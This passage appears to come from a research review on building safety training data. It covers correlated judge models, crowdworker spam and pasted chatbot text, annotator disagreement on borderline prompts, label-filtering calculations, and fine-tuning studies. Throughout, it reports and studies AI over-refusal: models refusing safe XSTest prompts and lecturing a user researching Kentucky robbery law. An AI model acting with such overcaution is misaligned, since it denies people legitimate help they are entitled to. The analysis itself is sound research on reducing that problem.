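Choosing judges from different developers helps somewhat. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labels for online shopping, judges' errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. The panel of 21 judges was equivalent to only about 2.6 independent judges, though unlike Kohli's panel it outperformed each of its members. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a similar figure of 3.5 for a panel of ten, and finds that changing the model family, instruction style or training seed didn't eliminate the shared errors.

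Asking the same model again helps even less. Glass and Miron found that a majority vote over five readings agreed with people on 82.4% of the 450 examples, compared with 83.3% for a single reading. Agreement rose to 92.0% only when they dropped the 150 examples on which the readings differed. Repeated readings identified the examples on which the model was uncertain, but couldn't correct mistakes it made every time.

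The risk is greater when the judge is closely related to the generator. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) is a safety benchmark updated by a largely automatic pipeline. GPT-5.4-mini writes the prompts, the larger GPT-5.4 criticises them, and GPT-5.4-mini revises them and later scores the tested models' answers. Human reviewers can check each stage but are optional. The paper acknowledges that relying on one judge may have introduced bias.

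The scoring gives full marks for a refusal and none for full compliance. If the writer and the critic both misclassify a harmless prompt as harmful, the judge will probably do the same and mark down every model that answers it. Three of the 14 models scored zero on advice in heavily regulated industries. They may have given dangerous advice, or some of the prompts may have been harmless. Someone would have to read the prompts and answers to find out. In a training set, the same error would pair a harmless question with a refusal.

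### Spam, cheating and pasted answers

All these checks depend on workers trying to do the job properly. Futurism, relaying a 2025 Inc. report based on internal Scale AI documents, describes a project in which many weren't. The project, "Bulba Experts", was supposed to employ specialists to help train Google's AI systems. Between March 2023 and April 2024, contributors flooded it with what the documents call spam, including gibberish, false information and GPT-generated text, and many still got paid. Scale disputed the story and said it had safeguards to detect and remove spam before anything reached customers. Both accounts could be true, since Scale may have removed the spam before delivering the data.

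Better measurements of chatbot use come from online surveys. In July and August 2025, Xu and Malkin paid 250 people on two crowdwork platforms to answer questions about drones and privacy, and recorded their typing, copying and pasting. They suspected chatbot use in under 10% of the responses on Prolific and over 80% on Amazon Mechanical Turk, but couldn't confirm it. About 50 people took part in each version of the survey. Most of the earlier estimates they cite are between 20% and 45%. None of these figures come from safety annotation, where vendors train and supervise people for longer, but annotators can use a chatbot to write prompts and answers at least as easily as to answer survey questions.

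When the same person writes a harmful prompt and its benign twin, the two share a style. Pasted chatbot text can also spoil this match in safety data. A chatbot may refuse to write the harmful prompt but will write the benign one, so the annotator may type the harmful prompt and paste the benign one. A reviewer who checks only whether each prompt is correctly labelled won't notice the difference in style.

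Hidden test questions are a poor way to catch workers using chatbots, because chatbots answer them at least as well as people do. Recording when people copy and paste was more useful in Xu and Malkin's surveys, although recording what workers type also raises the privacy concerns behind noyb's complaints against Scale. Blocking pasting reduced chatbot use on Mechanical Turk but also lowered the quality of the answers. On Prolific, Xu and Malkin asked one group of 50 not to use AI and found no sign that anyone had, but use there was already so low that the request may have made little difference.

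Weak evidence of cheating can also hurt honest workers. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) surveyed 100 researchers who had collected written answers from crowdworkers, and 44 of them had noticed text from a language model. Of these, 17 had rejected submissions and 17 had blocked workers, though the signs they relied on were often subjective or impossible to verify. The cases were clearest when workers said they had used AI or the researcher had allowed it. K2's outsourced annotators used language models openly. A vendor that permits this can ask annotators to mark which text came from a model, and the developer can then check whether harmful and harmless prompts contain similar amounts of model-written text.

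## More prompts or better-checked prompts

Checking uses up judgements that annotators could have spent on new prompts, so a developer with a fixed budget has to choose between a larger dataset and a more reliable one. One argument holds that reliability costs more than it seems to:

1. A varied set of prompts contains more borderline ones.
2. Annotators agree less often about borderline prompts than about clear ones.
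3. Filters that keep only the items annotators agree on therefore discard many borderline prompts.
4. Those prompts teach the model where the line between harmful and harmless lies, so the developer pays for reliable labels with the examples the model most needs.

### Variety doesn't always bring doubtful cases

Fifty explicit requests for help with fifty different crimes cover many topics, but hardly anyone would dispute their labels. Translating them into other languages adds variety but few doubtful cases. Varying who is asking does make labelling harder, for example when a chemist and a schoolchild both ask about explosions.

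Selecting for variety can even favour clear prompts. In *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) built a dataset of 2,400 examples called LIS. Like the Qwen developers, they used a sparse autoencoder to find the features that each prompt activates in a model. A program then repeatedly picked the harmful prompt that added the most new safety-related features per word. It ranked a 17-word question about escaping punishment for corporate fraud eighth. That question touches on legal loopholes, financial misconduct and accountability. A 212-word prompt ranked 18,773rd. It concerns an algorithm for predicting whether people's lives will improve, which the writer wants to use to justify violent protests. The long prompt is harder to judge, and it ranked near the bottom partly because the program divides by the number of words.

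So developers largely decide how many borderline prompts a varied dataset contains. The K2 team asked annotators to write them, and Meta deliberately collected them for Llama 3.

### Annotators do disagree more about hard cases

For *CHILLGuard* (2026), a Chinese safety classifier, three annotators trained on difficult examples and rules for resolving ambiguity, then independently labelled 1,000 prompts. They still disagreed, mostly about obscure, evasive prompts whose meaning depended on context, and much less about explicit harm.

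*Paved with True Intents* selected prompts that a strong safety classifier had got wrong. On 225 of these prompts, the annotators' kappa was only 0.55, although most of their disagreements were between neighbouring points on a four-point scale of harm. Their labels contradicted the original labels for 27.5% of the prompts. Some of the original labels were probably mistakes, since a correct classification looks like an error when the recorded label is wrong.

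The people who checked Neuwinger and colleagues' closely matched prompts likewise disputed far more of the harmless labels than the harmful ones.

### Disputed prompts can stay in the dataset

Some developers discard examples that their sources or judges disagree about. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) combined datasets with different safety standards and removed about 10% of the data as inconsistent. SingProbe's developers dropped hard cases when their judge models disagreed about whether an example was safe.

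Other projects keep such examples. For *TWGuard* (2026), at least two annotators labelled each item and settled disagreements by discussion. *DT-Guard* (2026) gave items with a two-to-one vote a third label, "Borderline", though its full process still removed more than 40% of 1.9 million raw samples. All of these projects train safety classifiers, which can use a third label. An SFT dataset needs an answer to each prompt instead of a label, but the answer can be partial, such as a general account of how thieves steal cars.

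Disagreement between models can also help a developer find useful prompts. For the half of LIS meant to reduce over-refusal, Li and colleagues started with harmless prompts and had a model rewrite them to look more dangerous. They kept a prompt only if a safety classifier flagged it and a second model judged it harmless. A filter requiring the two models to agree would have discarded all of these prompts.

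An experienced safety reviewer approved 91% of a sample of 200 prompts. The rest were actually harmful or too obviously harmless to be useful. This is a fairly good result for prompts chosen because they mislead a classifier, but it depends on one reviewer's judgement.

### What 30,000 judgements buy

Suppose a developer can pay for 30,000 labels marking prompts as harmful or harmless, and one prompt in five is borderline. Each annotator correctly labels 85% of clear prompts and 60% of borderline ones, and annotators make mistakes independently. The developer could get one label for each of 30,000 prompts or three for each of 10,000.

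If $p$ is the chance that an annotator is right, a majority of three is wrong when all three or exactly two are wrong:

$$P(\text{majority wrong}) = (1-p)^3 + 3p(1-p)^2$$

This comes to 6.1% for clear prompts and 35.2% for borderline ones. Three votes help much less on borderline prompts because each annotator does only slightly better than chance on them.

The developer could go further and keep only the prompts on which all three annotators agree. They can all be right or all be wrong, so

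$$P(\text{all agree}) = p^3 + (1-p)^3$$

They agree on 61.75% of the clear prompts and 28% of the borderline ones. Of the 10,000 prompts, 4,940 clear and 560 borderline ones remain.

| Method | Prompts kept | Wrong labels | Borderline prompts kept | Wrong labels among these |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One label each | 30,000 | 20.0% | 6,000 | 40.0% |
| Majority of three | 10,000 | 11.9% | 2,000 | 35.2% |
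| Only unanimous prompts | 5,500 | 2.8% | 560 | 22.9% |

Requiring unanimity nearly eliminates errors, but it also cuts the share of borderline prompts from 20% to about 10%. The remaining borderline labels are much less reliable than the low overall error rate suggests, since 128 of the 155 wrong labels left are on borderline prompts. A developer who paired each of those 128 prompts with a refusal would teach the model to over-refuse.

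The developer could restore the balance by starting with more borderline prompts. If they made up about 36% of the original 10,000, they would make up 20% of the prompts left after filtering. The filtered dataset would then have about 5,000 prompts, 5% of them mislabeled. That is a modest drawback, but real borderline prompts vary in difficulty, and the ones that survive filtering would tend to be the easiest.

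### When annotators make the same mistakes

Annotators who follow the same manual or see the same suggestion from a model often make the same mistakes. A simple way to include this is to suppose that, with probability $c$, all three give the same answer as if they were one person, and otherwise they judge independently. Then

$$P(\text{all agree}) = c + (1-c)\left[p^3+(1-p)^3\right]$$

$$P(\text{all wrong}) = c(1-p) + (1-c)(1-p)^3$$

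Here $c$ is also the correlation between two annotators' errors on prompts of the same type. With $c = 0.3$, close to the 0.34 that *SynthAVE* reported for judge models from different families, the majority vote is wrong 14.3% of the time, compared with 11.9% before. The error rate rises more for the unanimity filter, which keeps 6,850 prompts with 10.3% of their labels wrong, compared with 2.8% when errors are independent.

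The filtered dataset is larger and has a higher borderline share, 14.5%. Both figures would make a vendor's report look better, even though the labels had become worse. If the annotators always gave the same answer, the filter would remove nothing, 20% of the labels would be wrong, and the developer would have paid for three labels per prompt with no benefit over one.

Shared mistakes are probably also worse for training than random ones. If every annotator misunderstands the word "kill" in questions about stopping Unix processes, all those examples train the model to make the same error. With random mistakes, the dataset would also contain correct answers to similar questions, which would partly offset the wrong ones.

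### Clearer rules, or experts for hard prompts

The trade-off is much less severe if annotators get better at judging borderline prompts. Suppose the developer rewrites the policy and adds difficult examples, and accuracy on borderline prompts rises from 60% to 75%. Three annotators would then all agree on 43.75% of these prompts and would rarely all be wrong.

Alternatively, two annotators can label every prompt, with an expert deciding when they disagree. Suppose the expert is right 90% of the time and each expert judgement costs as much as five ordinary ones. The two annotators disagree on 30% of prompts overall, so each prompt costs an average of $2 + 0.30 \times 5 = 3.5$ ordinary judgements, and the budget covers about 8,570 prompts. The table again assumes that mistakes are independent.

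| Method | Prompts kept | Wrong labels | Borderline prompts kept | Wrong labels among these |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only unanimous prompts, original policy | 5,500 | 2.8% | 560 | 22.9% |
| Only unanimous prompts, clearer policy | 5,815 | 1.0% | 875 | 3.6% |
| Majority of three, clearer policy | 10,000 | 8.0% | 2,000 | 15.6% |
| Expert for disagreements, original policy | 8,570 | 8.0% | 1,714 | 20.8% |

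Even without a better policy, using an expert keeps three times as many borderline prompts as the unanimity filter, and the labels are slightly more reliable. The expert never sees most of the remaining errors, because both annotators agree on the wrong label for 16% of the borderline prompts.

The clearer policy does even better, as long as annotators can learn it and its rules are sound. The calculation counts a label as correct if it matches the policy, so a clear but mistaken rule, such as Surge's ban on medical advice, would score well.

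### How much safety data a model needs

While developing Llama 2, Meta ran an early test of how the amount of safety data affects a model. It trained six versions on preference data for the RLHF stage. Each version used the same 900,000 or so helpfulness examples, while the number of safety examples ranged from zero to about 100,000. As the amount of safety data grew, the average score from Meta's safety reward model rose and the most unsafe answers gradually disappeared. The average helpfulness score stayed the same, but false refusals became more common, especially on borderline prompts.

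Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, found that far less data can make a large difference. They fine-tuned the original 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on 20,000 ordinary instructions plus 100 to 2,000 safety examples, which paired Anthropic's red-teaming questions with answers by GPT-3.5. Without safety examples, the model gave unsafe answers to 44 of the 50 malicious instructions the researchers reviewed. Adding 500 to 1,000 safety examples was enough to make its answers substantially less harmful, with no clear loss on general tests.

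After training with 2,000 safety examples, the model responded with exaggerated caution to more than half of 50 safe prompts from an early version of XSTest. Bianchi and colleagues suspected that the training data had too few safe prompts like these. Safety data made up about 9% of the training mix, almost the same share as in Meta's largest mix, so the share alone is a poor predictor of how much a model will over-refuse.

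They also found that models trained on harmful questions, such as how to break into a house, complied with harmful commands more often than models trained on commands did. Training on a mixture of questions and commands worked about as well as training on commands alone. Mixing the two forms adds variety without adding doubtful cases, because the harm is the same in both and an annotator who can label one can label the other.

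In *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025) used the same safety data to test whether the choice of examples matters. They added 50 to 1,000 safety examples to 20,000 ordinary ones and fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on the mixture. One method picked safety examples at random. Another, behaviour-aware sampling, took only refusals of harmful requests and spread them evenly over harm categories. In the table, harm scores run from 0 to 4, and the attacks are harmful requests strengthened with jailbreak methods.

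| Safety examples added | Harm score, random | Harm score, behaviour-aware | Attacks that succeeded, random | Attacks that succeeded, behaviour-aware |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2.37 | – | About 58% | – |
| 50 | 2.16 | 2.07 | 50.73% | 46.94% |
| 150 | 1.48 | 1.19 | 27.39% | 20.39% |
| 250 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 14.36% | 11.87% |
| 500 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 8.70% | 7.79% |
| 1,000 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 7.12% | 6.25% |

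The first 500 random examples cut successful attacks by about 49 percentage points, and the next 500 by less than two. Careful selection helped most at around 150 examples, and its advantage had nearly disappeared by 500. Random samples of that size probably already covered the main harms.

The model refused more of XSTest's safe prompts as Pham and colleagues added more data, however they selected it. Behaviour-aware sampling removes one cause, the mistaken refusals in the original dataset. In one such refusal, someone wants to research Kentucky's laws on shop robberies and gets a lecture about robbery being illegal. But the sampling also removes every helpful answer to a harmless prompt, so none of the safety examples show the model when it should help.

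### The mix of harmful and borderline prompts

Li and colleagues compared LIS with TRIDENT-Edge, a public set of harmful prompts with safe answers, and WildJailbreak, which also includes borderline prompts. Half of LIS consists of harmful prompts chosen from TRIDENT-Edge, and the other half is the rewritten borderline prompts. The researchers trained a Llama 3.1 model that had no safety training and a Qwen3.5 base model on each dataset. The table shows average results over six sets of harmful prompts and five sets of borderline ones.

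| Training data | Examples | Llama: unsafe answers | Llama: borderline prompts refused | Qwen: unsafe answers | Qwen: borderline prompts refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LIS | 2,400 | 4.4% | 27.7% | 9.7% | 15.9% |
| TRIDENT-Edge, random sample | 2,400 | 2.3% | 52.0% | 5.1% | 35.4% |
| TRIDENT-Edge, all | 19,000 | 2.0% | 49.2% | 2.8% | 40.3% |
| WildJailbreak, random sample | 2,400 | 17.7% | 36.8% | 10.2% | 33.2% |
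| WildJailbreak, all | 262,000 | 10.8% | 28.5% | 10.1% | 28.5% |

Training on TRIDENT-Edge led to the fewest unsafe answers but much more over-refusal. Using eight times as much of it made little difference to the Llama model. Using the full WildJailbreak dataset reduced the Llama model's unsafe answers from 17.7% to 10.8%, so more data can still help when a small sample leaves a model fairly unsafe.

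LIS's advantage over WildJailbreak is less certain than the averages suggest. The Llama model trained on the full WildJailbreak dataset refused less often than the one trained on LIS on three of the five borderline tests, including XSTest (6.4% against 34.8%). LIS is slightly ahead on average because of FalseReject, where its model refused 10.5% of prompts and WildJailbreak's refused 48.7%. Li and colleagues modelled their rewriting method partly on FalseReject's, which may have helped LIS on that test. The result for Qwen is more convincing, with LIS ahead on four of the five tests.

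The harmful and borderline halves of LIS have very different effects. When the researchers trained the Llama model on 2,400 harmful prompts chosen in the same way, unsafe answers fell to 2.1%, but the model refused 56.5% of borderline prompts. When they used 2,400 borderline prompts instead, it refused only 18.1% of borderline prompts, but 27.4% of its answers to harmful prompts were unsafe. This supports the claim that borderline prompts teach the model something harmful ones don't, but it can't show whether prompts that annotators disagree about teach more than prompts they agree on.

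*STAR-1* shows a similar trade-off on a smaller scale. Its developers added 915 harmless variants to 1,000 harmful prompts. Across two reasoning models, the share of XSTest's safe prompts that the models answered rose from 68.9% to 78.1%, while the average share of safe answers to harmful prompts fell from 94.0% to 90.3%.

According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, Meta found that the best mix depended on the topic and the size of the model. It used a higher ratio of borderline prompts in the more challenging risk areas. The 8-billion-parameter model needed a larger proportion of safety data than the 70-billion-parameter model to reach comparable safety, and larger models were better at telling harmful and borderline prompts apart. Meta didn't publish the ratios.

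Lu, Sinha and Varakantham (2024) report in *Semantic Loss Guided Data Efficient Supervised Fine Tuning for Safe Responses* that models can over-refuse even without safe answers to harmful prompts in the training data. Instead of training on such answers, they penalised a model for coming close to harmful ones, using about one harmful example for every 200 ordinary ones. They also tried adding safe answers, written by another model, to prompts that only looked harmful, and found that this damaged the trained model's language abilities, so borderline data needs good answers as well as correct labels.

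### Strict selection

*STAR-1* began with 529,816 harmful prompts and removed near-duplicates, leaving 40,961. GPT-4o then scored each answer and its reasoning for safety, use of the relevant policy and accuracy. Only 2,368 examples got full marks on all three. The final step removed examples from the most common harm categories and sources until 1,000 remained.

The developers compared this set with 1,000 lower-scoring examples and with SafeChain, another dataset with reasoning. The table shows the average share of safe answers on four tests.

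| Training data | 1.5-billion-parameter model | 7-billion-parameter model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No additional training | 35.8% | 45.4% |
| SafeChain, 1,000 examples | 66.1% | 67.1% |
| SafeChain, 40,000 examples | 71.3% | 70.6% |
| STAR-1, 1,000 with lower scores | 76.0% | 83.9% |
| STAR-1, 1,000 with high scores | 90.3% | 93.3% |

Using forty times as much SafeChain data added only about four points on average, while choosing higher-scoring answers added 14 and 9 points. This is good evidence for checking answers carefully. But the scores measure how well an answer follows the policy, not whether annotators would agree about the prompt. All the prompts were also meant to be harmful, so the comparison doesn't show how a strict filter would affect a dataset that also contained borderline prompts.

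A filter can also work without labels from annotators. *SEAL* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives each example in a fine-tuning dataset a weight and compares two copies of a model during training. Both copies learn from the weighted examples, but the first also learns from a trusted safety dataset. If the first copy fits an example much worse than the second, that example probably conflicts with the safety data, and SEAL lowers its weight. The developer then trains on the highest-weighted examples.

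GPT-4 compared the resulting Llama 3 8B model's answers to a set of harmful instructions with those of a model trained on all the data. It preferred the SEAL model's answers 69.29% of the time, and those of a model trained on a random selection of the data 56.31% of the time. The rate was 64.49% when safety examples were added without filtering and 77.28% with both, so removing bad examples and adding good ones worked better together than either did alone.

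This method might also discard borderline prompts. A helpful answer about killing a Python process could conflict with a refusal to help kill a person, if training on one also shifts the model's answer to the other, as *Discern Truth from Falsehood* suggests. Shen and colleagues tested on harmful instructions, general instructions and a mixture of helpful and harmless dialogues. None of these sets focuses on borderline prompts, so the win rates wouldn't show such a loss.

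### Testing variety and label errors together

Some of these studies vary either the diversity of the prompts or the accuracy of their labels, but none varies both independently.

Li and colleagues chose 1,200 harmful prompts from another part of TRIDENT in five ways. Averaged over six tests, the resulting Llama models gave unsafe answers to 13.1% of test prompts when the training prompts were chosen at random, and 8.9% when they were chosen to cover the most features per word. Deliberately covering as few features as possible gave 13.2%, hardly worse than random choice, which weakens the evidence that coverage matters. The best method also favoured short prompts, which may explain some of its advantage.

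*Paved with True Intents* comes closest to testing label quality alone. It compares a safety classifier trained on the original labels with one trained on the new human labels for the same prompts. The average F1 score, which balances missed harmful prompts against false alarms, rose only from 0.800 to 0.811, although more than a quarter of the labels had changed. The classifier may have averaged out many of the original errors. The new labels were also far from perfect, given the annotators' moderate agreement. The effect might differ for a model that writes answers, because each wrong label can put a needless refusal or a harmful answer into its training data.

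These results suggest that a developer with a few hundred safety examples gains from spreading them over many harms, and that beyond about a thousand, better answers and more borderline prompts often help more than additional harmful prompts. The results don't show whether wrong labels do more damage in a varied dataset than in a narrow one, so a developer can't yet calculate how much accuracy to give up for more variety.

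The missing experiment would be fairly simple. A team could build nine datasets of equal size, combining three levels of variety with three rates of deliberately wrong labels on borderline prompts, and measure unsafe answers and over-refusal after fine-tuning on each. Fine-tuning on LIS took Li and colleagues 0.99 GPU-hours, so five runs on each of the nine datasets would take about 45 GPU-hours. They estimate that a single run on WildJailbreak would take 289 GPU-hours.
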